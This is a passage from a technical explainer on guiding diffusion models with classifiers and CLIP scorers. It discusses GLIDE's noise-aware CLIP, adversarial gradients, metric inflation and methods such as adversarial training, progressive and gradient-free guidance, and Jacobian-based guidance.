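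Its image encoder f(x_t, t) is a ViT-L, a large vision transformer that processes the image as a sequence of 256 patches, each 4×4 pixels. Nichol and colleagues trained it with the original CLIP loss and added noise according to the diffusion model's own schedule. Training ran for 390,000 iterations with about 32,000 image-text pairs per batch, or roughly 12.5 billion pairs counting repeats. Half of the data came from the original CLIP's dataset and half from the dataset for DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier text-to-image model. They then trained it for another 30,000 iterations on a broader collection of internet images.

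The code that Nichol and colleagues released, for a smaller model, shows how the encoder receives the noise level. Each of the 1,000 steps has its own learned vector, which the encoder places in front of the 256 image patches. After the last layer, the encoder reads the image's vector from that position, so this vector starts as a representation of the noise level and gradually takes in information from the patches. An ordinary CLIP encoder of this design starts with the same vector there for every image.

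Training such a model takes a lot of compute. *UPainting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) lists this as a drawback, because anyone who wants a noise-aware scorer must give up the many existing image-text models. Later noise-aware CLIP models take less compute to train. *Early Estimation of Language to Latent Alignment in Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, fine-tunes only the image encoder.

Li and colleagues also object that x_t is close to pure noise early in sampling, so even a noise-aware CLIP model can't match it to a caption well enough to give meaningful guidance. This is less clearly a fault, because the exact value function is nearly flat at that stage and a strong gradient would be wrong. In practice, though, the network's errors may be larger than the small correct gradient.

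### Comparison with a public CLIP model

In 2021, digital artists were already guiding diffusion models with the public CLIP models, which were trained on clean images. Most used a program by Katherine Crowson. The program needed random alterations of the image and several auxiliary losses to produce recognizable pictures. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it needed these because CLIP had never learned to recognize noisy or blurry images. If so, a noise-aware CLIP model should work without them.

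For the test, GLIDE trained a noise-aware ViT-B, a smaller vision transformer, on the original CLIP dataset. This was a sensible control because it ruled out better captions or more images as the source of any advantage. The ViT-B guided a 64×64 diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. That model expects a class label, so GLIDE gave it a different random one at every step and used the caption only in the CLIP guidance. The guidance scale was fixed at 15. GLIDE's second diffusion model then enlarged the results to 256×256.

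Crowson's program guided a 256×256 ImageNet model directly, with all its additions switched on. Nichol and colleagues judged that the simpler method, guidance with a noise-aware CLIP, produced images of equal or higher quality, and concluded that making CLIP noise-aware helps.

The comparison only weakly supports this conclusion. The pictures were judged by eye, and GLIDE reports no ratings or counts. The two methods also differed in more than the training noise. The noise-trained CLIP guided at 64×64 pixels, where there are 16 times fewer values to get wrong than at the 256×256 used by the other method. The CLIP models also had different input sizes. The model that enlarged the 64×64 images was itself a strong diffusion model, trained on far more varied images than ImageNet, and it may have repaired flaws left by the guidance. GLIDE does not report the decisive test, which would have been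 to train the same 64×64 ViT-B on clean images and put it through the same steps.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the public CLIP model's gradients carried real information in Crowson's program. Nichol and colleagues had trained a small version of GLIDE on data filtered to remove images of people, and in their tests it never produced a recognizable human. When they put this model into Crowson's program, the public CLIP model steered it to some recognizable facial expressions. The small model had seen hardly any faces, so much of what made the expressions recognizable must have come from CLIP. A scorer trained on clean images can thus supply meaningful directions with enough help. GLIDE's comparison suggests that training on noisy images makes much of that help unnecessary.

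### CLIP score and human judgement

Nichol and colleagues then compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance, using the full GLIDE model and captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They varied the guidance scale of both methods and computed several metrics on 64×64 images. Classifier-free guidance gave the best or nearly the best trade-off between precision and recall, and between FID and the Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier can easily label.

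GLIDE reports the opposite order for FID against CLIP score, the average dot product between image and caption embeddings. CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further than classifier-free guidance could. GLIDE computed this score with the public ViT-B/16 CLIP model, not the noise-aware model used for guidance.

To find out which metric to believe, they asked people. An evaluator saw two 256×256 images and chose either the one that looked more photorealistic or the one that better matched a caption. If neither was clearly better, each method received half a win. They first used such comparisons to find the best scale for each method separately, which was 3.0 for classifier-free guidance and 2.0 for CLIP guidance. Then they compared the two at these scales, along with unguided samples, collecting 1,000 judgements for each question. They turned the wins into Elo scores, the rating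 system used in chess:

| Method | Caption match | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

The expected win rate depends only on the difference between two Elo scores, and a lead of d points corresponds to a rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The formula in the paper has the sign reversed, evidently a misprint, since it would give the loser the higher score. Classifier-free guidance should therefore beat CLIP guidance in about 71% of comparisons for photorealism and 62% for caption match, counting each tie as half a win.

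Samples made with CLIP guidance have an expected win rate over unguided samples of about 69% for caption match, but only 52% for photorealism. The paper gives no error bars. If the 1,000 judgements were spread evenly over the three pairings, each win rate would have a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the 52% could easily be chance, while the other differences could not.

These figures make GLIDE an imperfect example of exploitation. People found that CLIP guidance improved the match with the caption, so the rise in CLIP score was at least partly real. But CLIP guidance ranked higher by CLIP score than it did when people judged how well the images matched their captions.

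The comparison is cleaner than it may seem, because in theory both methods were aiming at the same images. GLIDE's CLIP guidance starts from the diffusion model's prediction with the caption and adds the CLIP gradient at scale 2. With perfect networks, it follows

∇ log p(x_t | c) + 2·∇ log p(c | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t) + 3·∇ log p(c | x_t) + 0

where Bayes' rule turns the captioned term into the uncaptioned one plus one more copy of the guidance term. The right-hand side is exactly what classifier-free guidance follows at scale 3. Ho and Salimans had pointed out this equivalence for classifiers in general. It holds here if the scale of 2 applies to the dot product after multiplication by κ, as in the code that Nichol and colleagues released, although the formula in the paper omits κ.

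The scales that people liked best thus correspond to the same theoretical target, yet people could tell the results apart, so at least one of the networks must have been some way from its optimum. It was more likely the CLIP model, because people preferred the results of classifier-free guidance, though they might also have happened to like that method's errors.

### Were the images adversarial?

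Before running the human study, Nichol and colleagues hypothesized that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the CLIP model that computed the score. If so, part of the rise in CLIP score would have come from patterns that affect CLIP networks but mean nothing to a person.

Other work shows that CLIP scores are easy to inflate in this way. *FuseDream* (2021) applied a standard one-step attack to a natural photograph and obtained an almost identical picture with a much higher CLIP score. When it tried to turn a picture of a dog into a cat by maximizing the score, the score rose but the picture still showed a dog. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) changed the pixel values of noise images by at most 2/255, which was enough for them to score higher on a standard CLIP model than the outputs of Imagic, a strong image editor, for the text that Imagic had followed.

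These attacks used the gradient of the same network that then computed the score. In GLIDE, the guiding and scoring networks differed in size, input resolution and exposure to noise, so an adversarial pattern would have had to transfer from one to the other to affect the score. This is quite possible, since adversarial images often transfer between networks and these two shared a training objective and much of their data, but nobody checked whether it happened.

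The human study shows that people's judgments and CLIP scores disagree, but it doesn't establish why, although Nichol and colleagues present it as a way to verify the hypothesis. Adversarial patterns are one possible reason. Another is that CLIP scores may depend on different image qualities than people's judgments do. In the 2024 experiments, a standard CLIP model scored moderately noisier versions of images higher than the originals, so a high CLIP score doesn't indicate a clean, realistic picture. Guidance toward such a score could produce unattractive images that still show what the caption describes.

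GLIDE's comparison with DALL-E gives some support to this explanation. Nichol and colleagues tested DALL-E with and without reranking, which means generating many images and keeping those with the highest CLIP score. Reranking doesn't use gradients, so it can select an adversarial pattern that occurs by chance but can't construct one. Reranking DALL-E's images lowered GLIDE's win rate on caption match from 83% to 71% at one sampling setting and from 80% to 69% at another. GLIDE's win rate on photorealism changed little, going from 91% to 89% and from 84% to 87%. CLIP guidance gave GLIDE a clear gain in caption match and almost none in realism. Since reranking produced a similar pattern without gradients, adversarial gradients aren't needed to explain it.

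Classifier-free guidance may have won on caption match as well, despite its lower CLIP scores, because it relies on what a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters has learned about captions, while CLIP guidance relies on a far smaller ViT-L. Nichol and colleagues list this use of the diffusion model's own knowledge as an advantage of the method. A model that has learned less about captions would give worse guidance even if its gradient contained nothing adversarial, though adversarial gradients may still be needed to explain the result.

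The automatic and human results also come from different images. The CLIP scores were computed on 64×64 samples at a range of guidance scales, while people saw samples at one scale per method, after the second diffusion model had enlarged them. Enlarging the samples could have removed fine adversarial patterns or turned them into visible flaws. Using both the public CLIP model and one made robust to adversarial attacks to score the images people judged would have better distinguished the explanations. If CLIP guidance lost its advantage in the robust model's scores, adversarial patterns would be the likely cause.

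People also never judged images that GLIDE's diffusion model made when guided by a CLIP model trained on clean images, so the study doesn't show whether training on noise made exploitation milder, worse or neither. It does show that guidance from a scorer trained on the sampler's own noise levels can still raise a related score by more than human judges think the images deserve.

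## What training on noise does not fix

A classifier's training loss depends on the probabilities it returns, but guidance follows the gradient of those probabilities. A classifier can return nearly the right probability for every noisy image and still have steep gradients between those images. Researchers have tried to improve the gradients of noise-aware classifiers by changing their training, their input or the way the sampler uses them.

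### Equal losses, different gradients

The usual argument that training leaves gradients undetermined comes from research on explaining classifiers' decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider a classifier with one logit f_i(x) per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i | x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

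Adding the same function g(x) to every logit f_i(x) leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g(x)) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. The loss and accuracy therefore stay the same, but the gradient of each logit becomes ∇f_i(x) + ∇g(x). Since g can be any differentiable function, two classifiers with identical predictions can have completely different logit gradients.

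*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) extends the argument to diffusion models. The cancellation works for any input, including a noisy x_t, so training on noise does not restrict g. The paper presents this as a weakness of ordinary classifier guidance.

The theorem is correct, but it does not apply to guidance with normalized probabilities, because the sampler follows the gradient of log p(y | x_t), in which g cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise note that the shift changes the gradients of the logits but not those of the loss, which for class y is −log p(y | x). Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, show the difference on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They increased every logit by ten times the summed activity at the top-left position of a late layer. Heatmaps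 computed from logit gradients then highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while those from probability gradients still highlighted the object.

A weaker version of the argument does apply to guidance. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradients of the loss can also differ greatly between classifiers whose losses barely differ. For example, adding the ripple 0.001·sin(10,000·u·x) to the target class's logit, where u is a unit vector, changes no log-probability by more than 0.001 on any image, clean or noisy, so the average loss hardly changes. But it changes the slope of log p(y | x) along u by up to 10·(1 − p), which is 5 where the target class's probability p is one half. That is about six times the steepest slope that a classifier averaged over noise with σ = 1 could have there.

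Training on noise thus puts little pressure on a classifier to remove such ripples, though trained networks may not contain them. Srinivas and Fleuret tried to explain why the gradients of ordinary classifiers look so orderly. They hypothesized that exp(f_i(x)) acts as an unnormalized density of the images in class i, and that training incidentally brings it close to the real density. When they deliberately brought it closer, the gradients became more interpretable, but accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs, fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

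Another option is to train the gradient directly. Kawar and colleagues describe a method by Chao and colleagues (2021) that trains a diffusion model, freezes it, and then trains a classifier whose gradient supplements the model's estimate. Chao and colleagues demonstrated it only on 32×32-pixel images.

### The last steps of sampling

Averaging a loss over noise limits its slope to about 0.80·C/σ_t, where C is the largest absolute value of the loss. Even if training on noise worked as well as averaging, this limit would loosen as the noise shrinks. It would reach 80·C at σ_t = 0.01, the lowest noise level on the standard linear schedule of 1,000 steps, and there would be no limit at σ_t = 0. At this end of the schedule, a noise-aware classifier learns from nearly clean images, so it has little more protection against steep slopes than a classifier trained on clean images.

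The sampler partly compensates, because it multiplies the gradient by the covariance of the current step, which is roughly β_t, the variance of the noise that step t adds during training. At step 500, σ_t is about 0.96 and β_t about 0.010. At step 10, near the end of sampling, they are about 0.044 and 0.00028. The largest push the limit allows is β_t·0.80·C/σ_t, so it is about 60% as large at step 10 as at step 500.

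However, the change in the loss is the push multiplied by the slope, and the slope can be much steeper at step 10. The limit therefore allows a change in the loss about 13 times as large at step 10 as at step 500, from a smaller change to the image. This makes adversarial changes possible. The last steps also set the fine detail, and few denoising steps remain to remove an unwanted pattern.

### Adversarial training on noisy images

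Kawar and colleagues combined training on noise with adversarial training. They trained Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier architecture from scratch on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels. For each example, they added noise to a photograph and then attacked the noisy image with up to seven gradient steps that raised the classifier's loss, keeping the total change to a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. They stopped the attack as soon as the classifier was wrong, because a full attack on a very noisy image could overwhelm a classifier early in training. They then trained the classifier to give the attacked image its correct label.

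At this resolution, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 22, which is 44 times the attack's maximum length. The attack still matters because of its direction, which random noise would almost never match.

Kawar and colleagues argue that adversarial training rules out arbitrary gradients because the attack depends on those gradients. This argument fails for the function g, because the attack follows the gradient of the loss, and g cancels out of that gradient. But adversarial training does penalize a classifier whose probabilities change sharply within a distance of 0.5, which is the fault that matters for guidance.

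Kawar and colleagues compared the gradients of two classifiers at the clean end of the schedule by setting the noise-level input to zero and changing photographs to maximize the probability of a different class. Gradients from the classifier that Dhariwal and Nichol trained on noise added more adversarial noise to the pictures, while those from the adversarially trained classifier added more features of the target class. Kawar and colleagues judged the pictures by eye, but the result fits the weak limit on slopes at low noise.

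For the main experiment, both classifiers guided the same diffusion model, which also received the class label. Each used the guidance scale that had worked best for it, and each method produced 50,000 images:

| Guidance | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-aware classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained noise-aware classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

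These figures alone could reflect a different balance between quality and variety. The comparison at equal scales is more convincing because, at scale 1, guidance with the adversarially trained classifier gave both higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53). The gain in FID was small. It nearly vanished on CIFAR-10 (32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes), where the best FIDs were 7.58 and 7.62, compared with 7.67 without guidance.

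Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair made with the same class and starting noise, and asked which image was more realistic and fitted the label better. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one, with no preference in the rest. The adversarially trained classifier won 61.5% of the pairs and lost 31.5%. As a held-out score, these ratings are better evidence than FID that adversarial training improved the guidance. They also show that the ordinary noise-aware classifier was often good enough. Where the ordinary classifier won, the main reasons were lighting, saturation and focus.

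Kawar and colleagues guide a diffusion model that already has the label. With perfect networks, it would sample the class correctly without further guidance, so adding guidance at a scale of 1 sharpens the distribution. They nevertheless take the fact that 1 was the best scale as a sign that their classifier's gradients agree with theory.

### Adding a denoised image to the input

The denoising-augmented classifier in *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) receives both x_t and the clean image that the diffusion model predicts from it. An extra input layer handles the predicted image, and the rest of the network is the same as in an ordinary noise-aware classifier.

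The gradient now has two parts. One goes directly through x_t, and the other goes back through the diffusion model. Sastry and colleagues prove that, for a perfect diffusion model, the second part contains the factor

Cov[m_t | x_t] / σ_t²

where m_t is the clean image, scaled as it appears in x_t. The covariance describes how the plausible clean images behind x_t differ from each other. Multiplying by it strengthens the gradient in directions in which these images vary and weakens it in the others.

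If clean images follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v along some direction, the factor in that direction is v/(v + σ_t²). With σ_t = 0.1, the factor is 0.99 for a direction in which images have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.01 for one in which the standard deviation is 0.01. A push in the second direction, which would create a pattern that real images hardly ever contain, becomes 100 times weaker. At σ_t = 0.01 the second factor rises to 0.5, so this protection also fades at the end of sampling. The part of the gradient that goes directly through x_t is never weakened in this way.

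In tests with noise levels drawn evenly from the schedule, the second input raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 33.8% to 36.1% on ImageNet. Blanking the noisy image reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 50.1%, while blanking the denoised one reduced it to chance. The classifier evidently relied mostly on the denoised image, although a blank input is unlike anything in its training data.

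Guidance improved too. FID fell from 2.81 to 2.34 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.44 to 5.24 on ImageNet, where precision and recall stayed at 0.81 and 0.49. The gradients also looked more like the objects in the pictures. But Sastry and colleagues collected no human ratings and did not score the guided images with other classifiers, so better accuracy may explain the gains just as well as less adversarial gradients would. The method is slower because each guidance step requires differentiating through the diffusion model.

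### Guidance toward several classes

Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023), in *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, describe an adversarial effect in noise-aware classifiers. Their examples include badly malformed cats, leopards and tigers that the guiding classifier labels with high confidence. They attribute this to guiding samples toward a single class from the start, which suppresses features that the class shares with related classes.

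Their method, progressive guidance, replaces ∇ log p(y | x_t) with a weighted sum over all classes:

Σ_i s_i·∇ log p(i | x_t)

The guidance term Σ_i s_i·∇ log p_i, whose weights s_i add up to 1, is the gradient of −KL(s ‖ p), so it moves the classifier's probabilities toward the weights. When the two match, the term becomes Σ_i p_i·∇ log p_i = Σ_i ∇p_i, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. In ordinary guidance all the weight is on the target class, so the term keeps pushing until that class's probability reaches 1.

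The initial weights depend on how similar ChatGPT's descriptions of the classes are, as measured by CLIP's text encoder. For a leopard, the initial weight is only 0.0022 on "leopard" and 0.0016 on "tiger", with the rest spread over the other ImageNet classes. The weight on "leopard" grows to 0.36 halfway through sampling and 0.99 at the end. Early guidance therefore targets a much less certain class prediction, which is sensible when x_t contains little information about the class. The method needs this schedule to work well. With fixed weights, FID on 64×64-pixel ImageNet was 73.1, compared with 5.16 for the full method and 6.40 for ordinary classifier guidance.

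Dinh and colleagues measured the adversarial effect by classifying the finished images with several networks not used for guidance. They first tuned the guidance scales so that both methods had almost the same FID, 4.58 and 4.56, on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. Average accuracy was 79.65% with ordinary guidance and 85.04% with progressive guidance, a gain that a pattern fooling only the guiding classifier would not produce.

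But the images may also have become more typical of their classes. In a nearly identical comparison, with FIDs of 4.58 and 4.53, recall fell from 0.52 to 0.49. The held-out networks were also ordinary image classifiers, so adversarial patterns could transfer to them.

Classifier-free guidance still did slightly better on this test. Dinh and colleagues combined progressive guidance with another method that strengthens the gradient late in sampling. The combination reached 86.60%, against 87.14% for classifier-free guidance at a similar FID. It took 341 GPU-hours to generate 50,000 images, compared with 487 for classifier-free guidance.

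Progressive guidance is almost the same as ordinary classifier guidance by the last steps, so it doesn't address the steep gradients possible at low noise. Dinh and colleagues also don't solve the cases where the diffusion model and the classifier pull in conflicting directions. The resulting images lack the features of the target class, but they are not adversarial because the classifier gives them low confidence.

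### Does classifier guidance attack the metrics?

Ho and Salimans suspected that classifier guidance improves both FID and the Inception Score by attacking Inception, the image classifier behind these metrics. They also suggested that it might make diffusion models resemble GANs, whose generators are trained against a classifier that tells real images from generated ones. GANs were already known to do well on such metrics.

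Their answer was to produce similar gains without a classifier. On ImageNet at 128×128 pixels, the results with 256 sampling steps were:

| Classifier-free guidance scale | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra guidance) | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance reached an FID of 2.97. Classifier-free guidance runs the diffusion model twice per step, so Ho and Salimans consider 128 steps the fairer comparison for speed. At 128 steps, the best FID for classifier-free guidance was 3.02, almost the same.

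The experiment shows that guidance can improve both metrics without following a classifier's gradient. It does not show that classifier guidance improves them by making better images, because two methods can reach the same FID for different reasons. GLIDE's human ratings favoured classifier-free guidance over guidance with a noise-aware CLIP model, and they are better evidence that the two methods differ in quality. A high Inception Score does not prove that images are good either, since the score in the table kept rising long after FID had begun to worsen.

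Classifier-free guidance may also resemble classifier guidance in its effects. Zhao and Schwing (2026), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance from a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, found that on one-dimensional data both methods push samples away from the boundaries between classes. Guidance can thus favour images that are easy to classify even without a classifier's gradient, and a classifier-based metric may give those images higher scores as a result.

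### Using a classifier without its gradient

If the gradient is the problem, the sampler can use only the classifier's predictions. *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (Shenoy, Pan and colleagues, 2024; published at WACV 2026, a computer vision conference) does this with a diffusion model that accepts class labels.

The sampler first computes a predicted clean image, and an ordinary clean-trained classifier labels it. If the probability p of the desired class is below a threshold τ, the method picks the most probable other class as the reference. It then runs the diffusion model with each of the two labels and exaggerates the difference:

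D̂ = ω·D(x_t, desired class) − (ω − 1)·D(x_t, reference class)

This is classifier-free guidance with a rival class in place of the blank label. With perfect networks, the difference is the gradient of log [p(desired | x_t) / p(reference | x_t)], computed entirely by the diffusion model. The classifier chooses only the rival and the guidance scale:

ω = 1 + α·exp(−β·(p − τ))

In the text-to-image experiments, α was 2.5 and both β and τ were 1. The scale is then about 7.1 when the desired class has a probability of 0.1, and 3.8 when it has a probability of 0.9.

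On ImageNet at 512×512 pixels, a classifier assigned 95.4% of the images to the intended class, compared with 94.9% for classifier-free guidance. The Fréchet distance, computed like FID but with features from the DINOv2 network, fell from 51.80 to 40.71. Most of this drop probably has nothing to do with the classifier. Shenoy and colleagues made the reference prediction with a small diffusion model that had a sixteenth of the usual training. In a variant that guided only the later steps, replacing this model with a fully trained small model raised the distance from 36.89 to 51.21, close to the result for classifier-free guidance.

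The choice of rival matters. Shenoy and colleagues report that picking it at random gave at most 88.1% correct labels, while the variant with the classifier reached 93.0%. A ResNet-18 with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet gave 92.8% correct labels, almost as many as the 93.1% from a ResNet-152 with 82.3% accuracy. This is plausible because little information passes from the classifier to the sampler.

The method never computes a gradient from the classifier, so no adversarial gradient can enter the image. But errors in the classifier's predictions still affect the choice of rival and the guidance scale. These predictions are less accurate early in sampling, so on ImageNet Shenoy and colleagues ran several extra denoising steps to give the classifier a better clean image. A classifier's confidence on such images can also be badly calibrated, and in this method that confidence directly sets the strength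 of the guidance.

Removing the gradient does not guarantee that a higher score means better images. In a test with 525 bird species and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of correctly classified images rose from 27.3% with classifier-free guidance to 32.3% with gradient-free classifier guidance, but the Fréchet distance worsened from 394.0 to 418.8. The same classifier was used to guide and evaluate the images, so the share classified correctly is not a held-out score. Combining both kinds of guidance improved the distance to 377.6 and kept the share at 32.4%, but doubled the number of times the diffusion model ran.

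Contrasting a prompt with a rival label can make the diffusion model's errors worse. Stable Diffusion misread "tit mouse", the name of a bird, as a kind of mouse, and contrasting that prompt with another bird species made the mouse features stronger. The method also needs a rival label that the diffusion model understands, and a reward model that returns only a rating can't supply one.

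## Scoring the predicted clean image instead

Users can avoid retraining a scorer on noisy images by applying one trained on clean images to the predicted clean image. The gradient then passes back through the diffusion model, which weakens many adversarial patterns. However, the predicted image is an average of many possible images, so scoring it can give the wrong guidance even when the scorer has no flaws.

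### From predicted noise to a guidance gradient

A guided step starts with the diffusion model's noise prediction, ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t). Subtracting this noise from x_t and undoing the scaling gives the predicted clean image:

x̂_0 = (x_t − σ_t·ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

The scorer then returns r(x̂_0). Backpropagation through the scorer and then the diffusion model gives the gradient of this score with respect to x_t, which the sampler uses in the usual guidance step. If the diffusion model works in latents and the scorer in pixels, a decoder must turn the predicted latent into an image before scoring, and the gradient passes through the decoder too.

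The predicted image is an average because the diffusion model learns by squared error. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, so a perfect network returns E[ε | x_t]. Now take the mean of both sides of x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + σ_t·ε over every combination of clean image and noise that could have produced x_t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·E[x_0 | x_t] + σ_t·E[ε | x_t]

Solving for E[x_0 | x_t] gives the formula for x̂_0. Since −ε̂/σ_t approximates ∇ log p(x_t), the same result can also take the form

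E[x_0 | x_t] = (x_t + σ_t²·∇ log p(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

This is Tweedie's formula, and it requires no extra network or second run of the diffusion model. *Improved denoising diffusion probabilistic models with efficient non-diagonal covariance modeling* (2026) cites the statisticians Robbins and Efron for the formula.

Dividing by √ᾱ_t magnifies errors in the noise prediction, though. On the standard linear schedule of 1,000 steps, σ_t/√ᾱ_t is about 0.04 at step 10, 3.4 at step 500 and 157 at step 1,000. If the noise prediction is off by 0.01 at a pixel, the predicted clean image is off by 0.034 there at step 500 and by 1.57 at step 1,000, which is most of the pixel range from −1 to 1.

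### What the gradient loses on the way back

By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches x_t is

∇r(x̂_0(x_t)) = Jᵀ·∇r(x̂_0), with J = ∂x̂_0/∂x_t

J is the denoiser's Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each value in the predicted clean image changes when each value in the noisy one does. For a perfect diffusion model, it has a simple form. Bayes' rule gives

∇ log p(x_0 | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | x_0) − ∇ log p(x_t)

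where all gradients are with respect to x_t. The first term on the right is (√ᾱ_t·x_0 − x_t)/σ_t², because the noise is Gaussian. The second is (√ᾱ_t·x̂_0 − x_t)/σ_t², by Tweedie's formula. Their difference is (√ᾱ_t/σ_t²)·(x_0 − x̂_0). Differentiating the average x̂_0 = ∫ x_0·p(x_0 | x_t) dx_0 therefore gives

J = (√ᾱ_t/σ_t²)·E[x_0·(x_0 − x̂_0)ᵀ | x_t] = (√ᾱ_t/σ_t²)·Cov[x_0 | x_t]

Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025) prove this version in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*. For flow models that mix image and noise as t·x_0 + (1 − t)·ε, the factor in front becomes t/(1 − t)², which is again the image's weight divided by the noise variance.

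The Jacobian multiplies the scorer's gradient by √ᾱ_t·v/σ_t² along a direction in which the clean images that could have produced x_t have variance v. If those images don't vary along a direction, v is zero and that component of the gradient disappears. This filter acts on the whole gradient, while the denoising-augmented classifier applies the same kind of filter to only one part of its gradient.

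In that classifier's example, clean images have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 along the two directions. At step 500, the Jacobian multiplies the gradient by 0.28 in the first direction and by 0.00003 in the second, a ratio of about 9,200. At step 10, the ratio is only about 20, so this protection also fades at the end of sampling.

The filter can't remove an adversarial pattern that lies within the normal variation of images. If plausible images vary equally in 1,000 directions and not at all in the rest, the Jacobian removes about 92% of the squared length of the gradient from the earlier linear scorer with 12,288 random weights. But a push along what remains still moves the score √1,000 ≈ 32 times as far as a random push of the same length within those 1,000 directions. Without the filter, the ratio was 111. This fits Shen and colleagues' comparison of two classifiers, in which a clean-trained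 ResNet-50 still gave adversarial guidance when it scored the predicted clean image.

Real diffusion models also filter the scorer's gradient less cleanly than the formula implies. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, but *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) points out that the Jacobian of an arbitrary network need not have either property. Hen and colleagues checked Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model for 256×256-pixel ImageNet, using 50 samples per noise level. Its Jacobian was clearly asymmetric, and the smallest eigenvalue was negative. Along a direction with a negative eigenvalue, the sampler pushes x_t the opposite way from the scorer's gradient. The cause resembles the problem with noise-aware classifiers, since training fits the denoiser's output but leaves its derivatives largely unconstrained.

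The largest eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian look more reassuring. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, computed the ten leading eigenvectors for three ImageNet models, using 100 photographs at each noise level. When they changed the noisy input along each eigenvector, the predicted image changed meaningfully in the two larger models and varied less in the smallest. Models that generated better images had larger eigenvalues, even though the models' denoising errors were almost the same. Classifier-free guidance made the differences bigger.

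Graikos and colleagues did not test scorers, but their result implies that the same scorer and guidance scale should produce stronger guidance in a diffusion model with larger eigenvalues, so a scale tuned on one model may not suit another. They also found that training a model to respond less to random changes in its input improved its images, which suggests that ordinary training leaves some sensitivity to patterns irrelevant to the data. A scorer's gradient can pass through the model along those patterns.

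### Guidance without the Jacobian

Differentiating through the diffusion model uses a lot of memory, because the computer has to keep the network's intermediate results until it has computed the gradient. Vaeth and colleagues describe the increase in memory as dramatic, even though their images were small. Dandapanthula and Boffi, who worked with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, had to discard intermediate results and recompute them to fit the calculation on a 48-gigabyte graphics card. Guiding only five steps also lengthened sampling from 7–15 seconds to 11–23 seconds per image.

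A method that needs less computation stops the gradient at x̂_0. It multiplies ∇r(x̂_0) by a step-dependent number and applies the result directly, as though J were a multiple of the identity matrix. This keeps everything that the Jacobian would have filtered out. In the example with 1,000 directions, 92% of the squared length of the push would go into patterns that no plausible image contains, and later denoising steps would have to remove them.

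Skipping the Jacobian also loses the connections between different parts of the output. Shen and colleagues encountered this problem with a diffusion model for human motion, which generates a sequence of body positions. Their loss was the squared distance between the person's final position and a target, so its gradient with respect to the predicted clean motion is zero in every frame but the last. Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion (MPGD), which skips the Jacobian, therefore guided only the last frame toward the target. It struggled to reach the target, and Shen and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

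The covariance spreads the gradient across the frames. Suppose the position in each of the last two frames has variance 1 and the covariance between them is 0.95. A gradient of (0, 1) then becomes proportional to (0.95, 1), so the person walks toward the target instead of jumping there in the last frame. FreeDoM, a method that keeps the Jacobian, reduced the squared distance to the target from 48.88 to 1.64 for the prompt "the person is walking", but its penalty for hitting obstacles rose from 0 to 7.55. The test used no neural scorer, so adversarial gradients can't explain MPGD's failure.

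For images, an extra component can partly replace the Jacobian. One version of MPGD passes the changed image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, which tends to remove patterns unlike those in real images. Shen and colleagues compared this version with FreeDoM on 1,000 faces per task and found that it matched requested segmentation maps less closely (a distance of 1,976 against 1,657) but requested captions slightly more closely (10.78 against 11.17). The methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the Jacobian's effect, but it shows that leaving the Jacobian out need not ruin the results.

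Hen and colleagues isolated the Jacobian's effect in image restoration, where the reward measures how well an image agrees with a blurred or incomplete photograph. They derived two guidance vectors from the same assumptions, v without the Jacobian and u = J·v with it. Their method follows the direction of u but chooses the length that brings the result closest to v. It produced more natural-looking restorations than earlier methods, with equal or better pixel accuracy. These results suggest that the trained network's Jacobian provides useful directions despite its faults, but that its effect on length needs correcting. However, the reward here is a known formula, and the Jacobian's faults might matter more with a neural scorer.

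### The average is blurry

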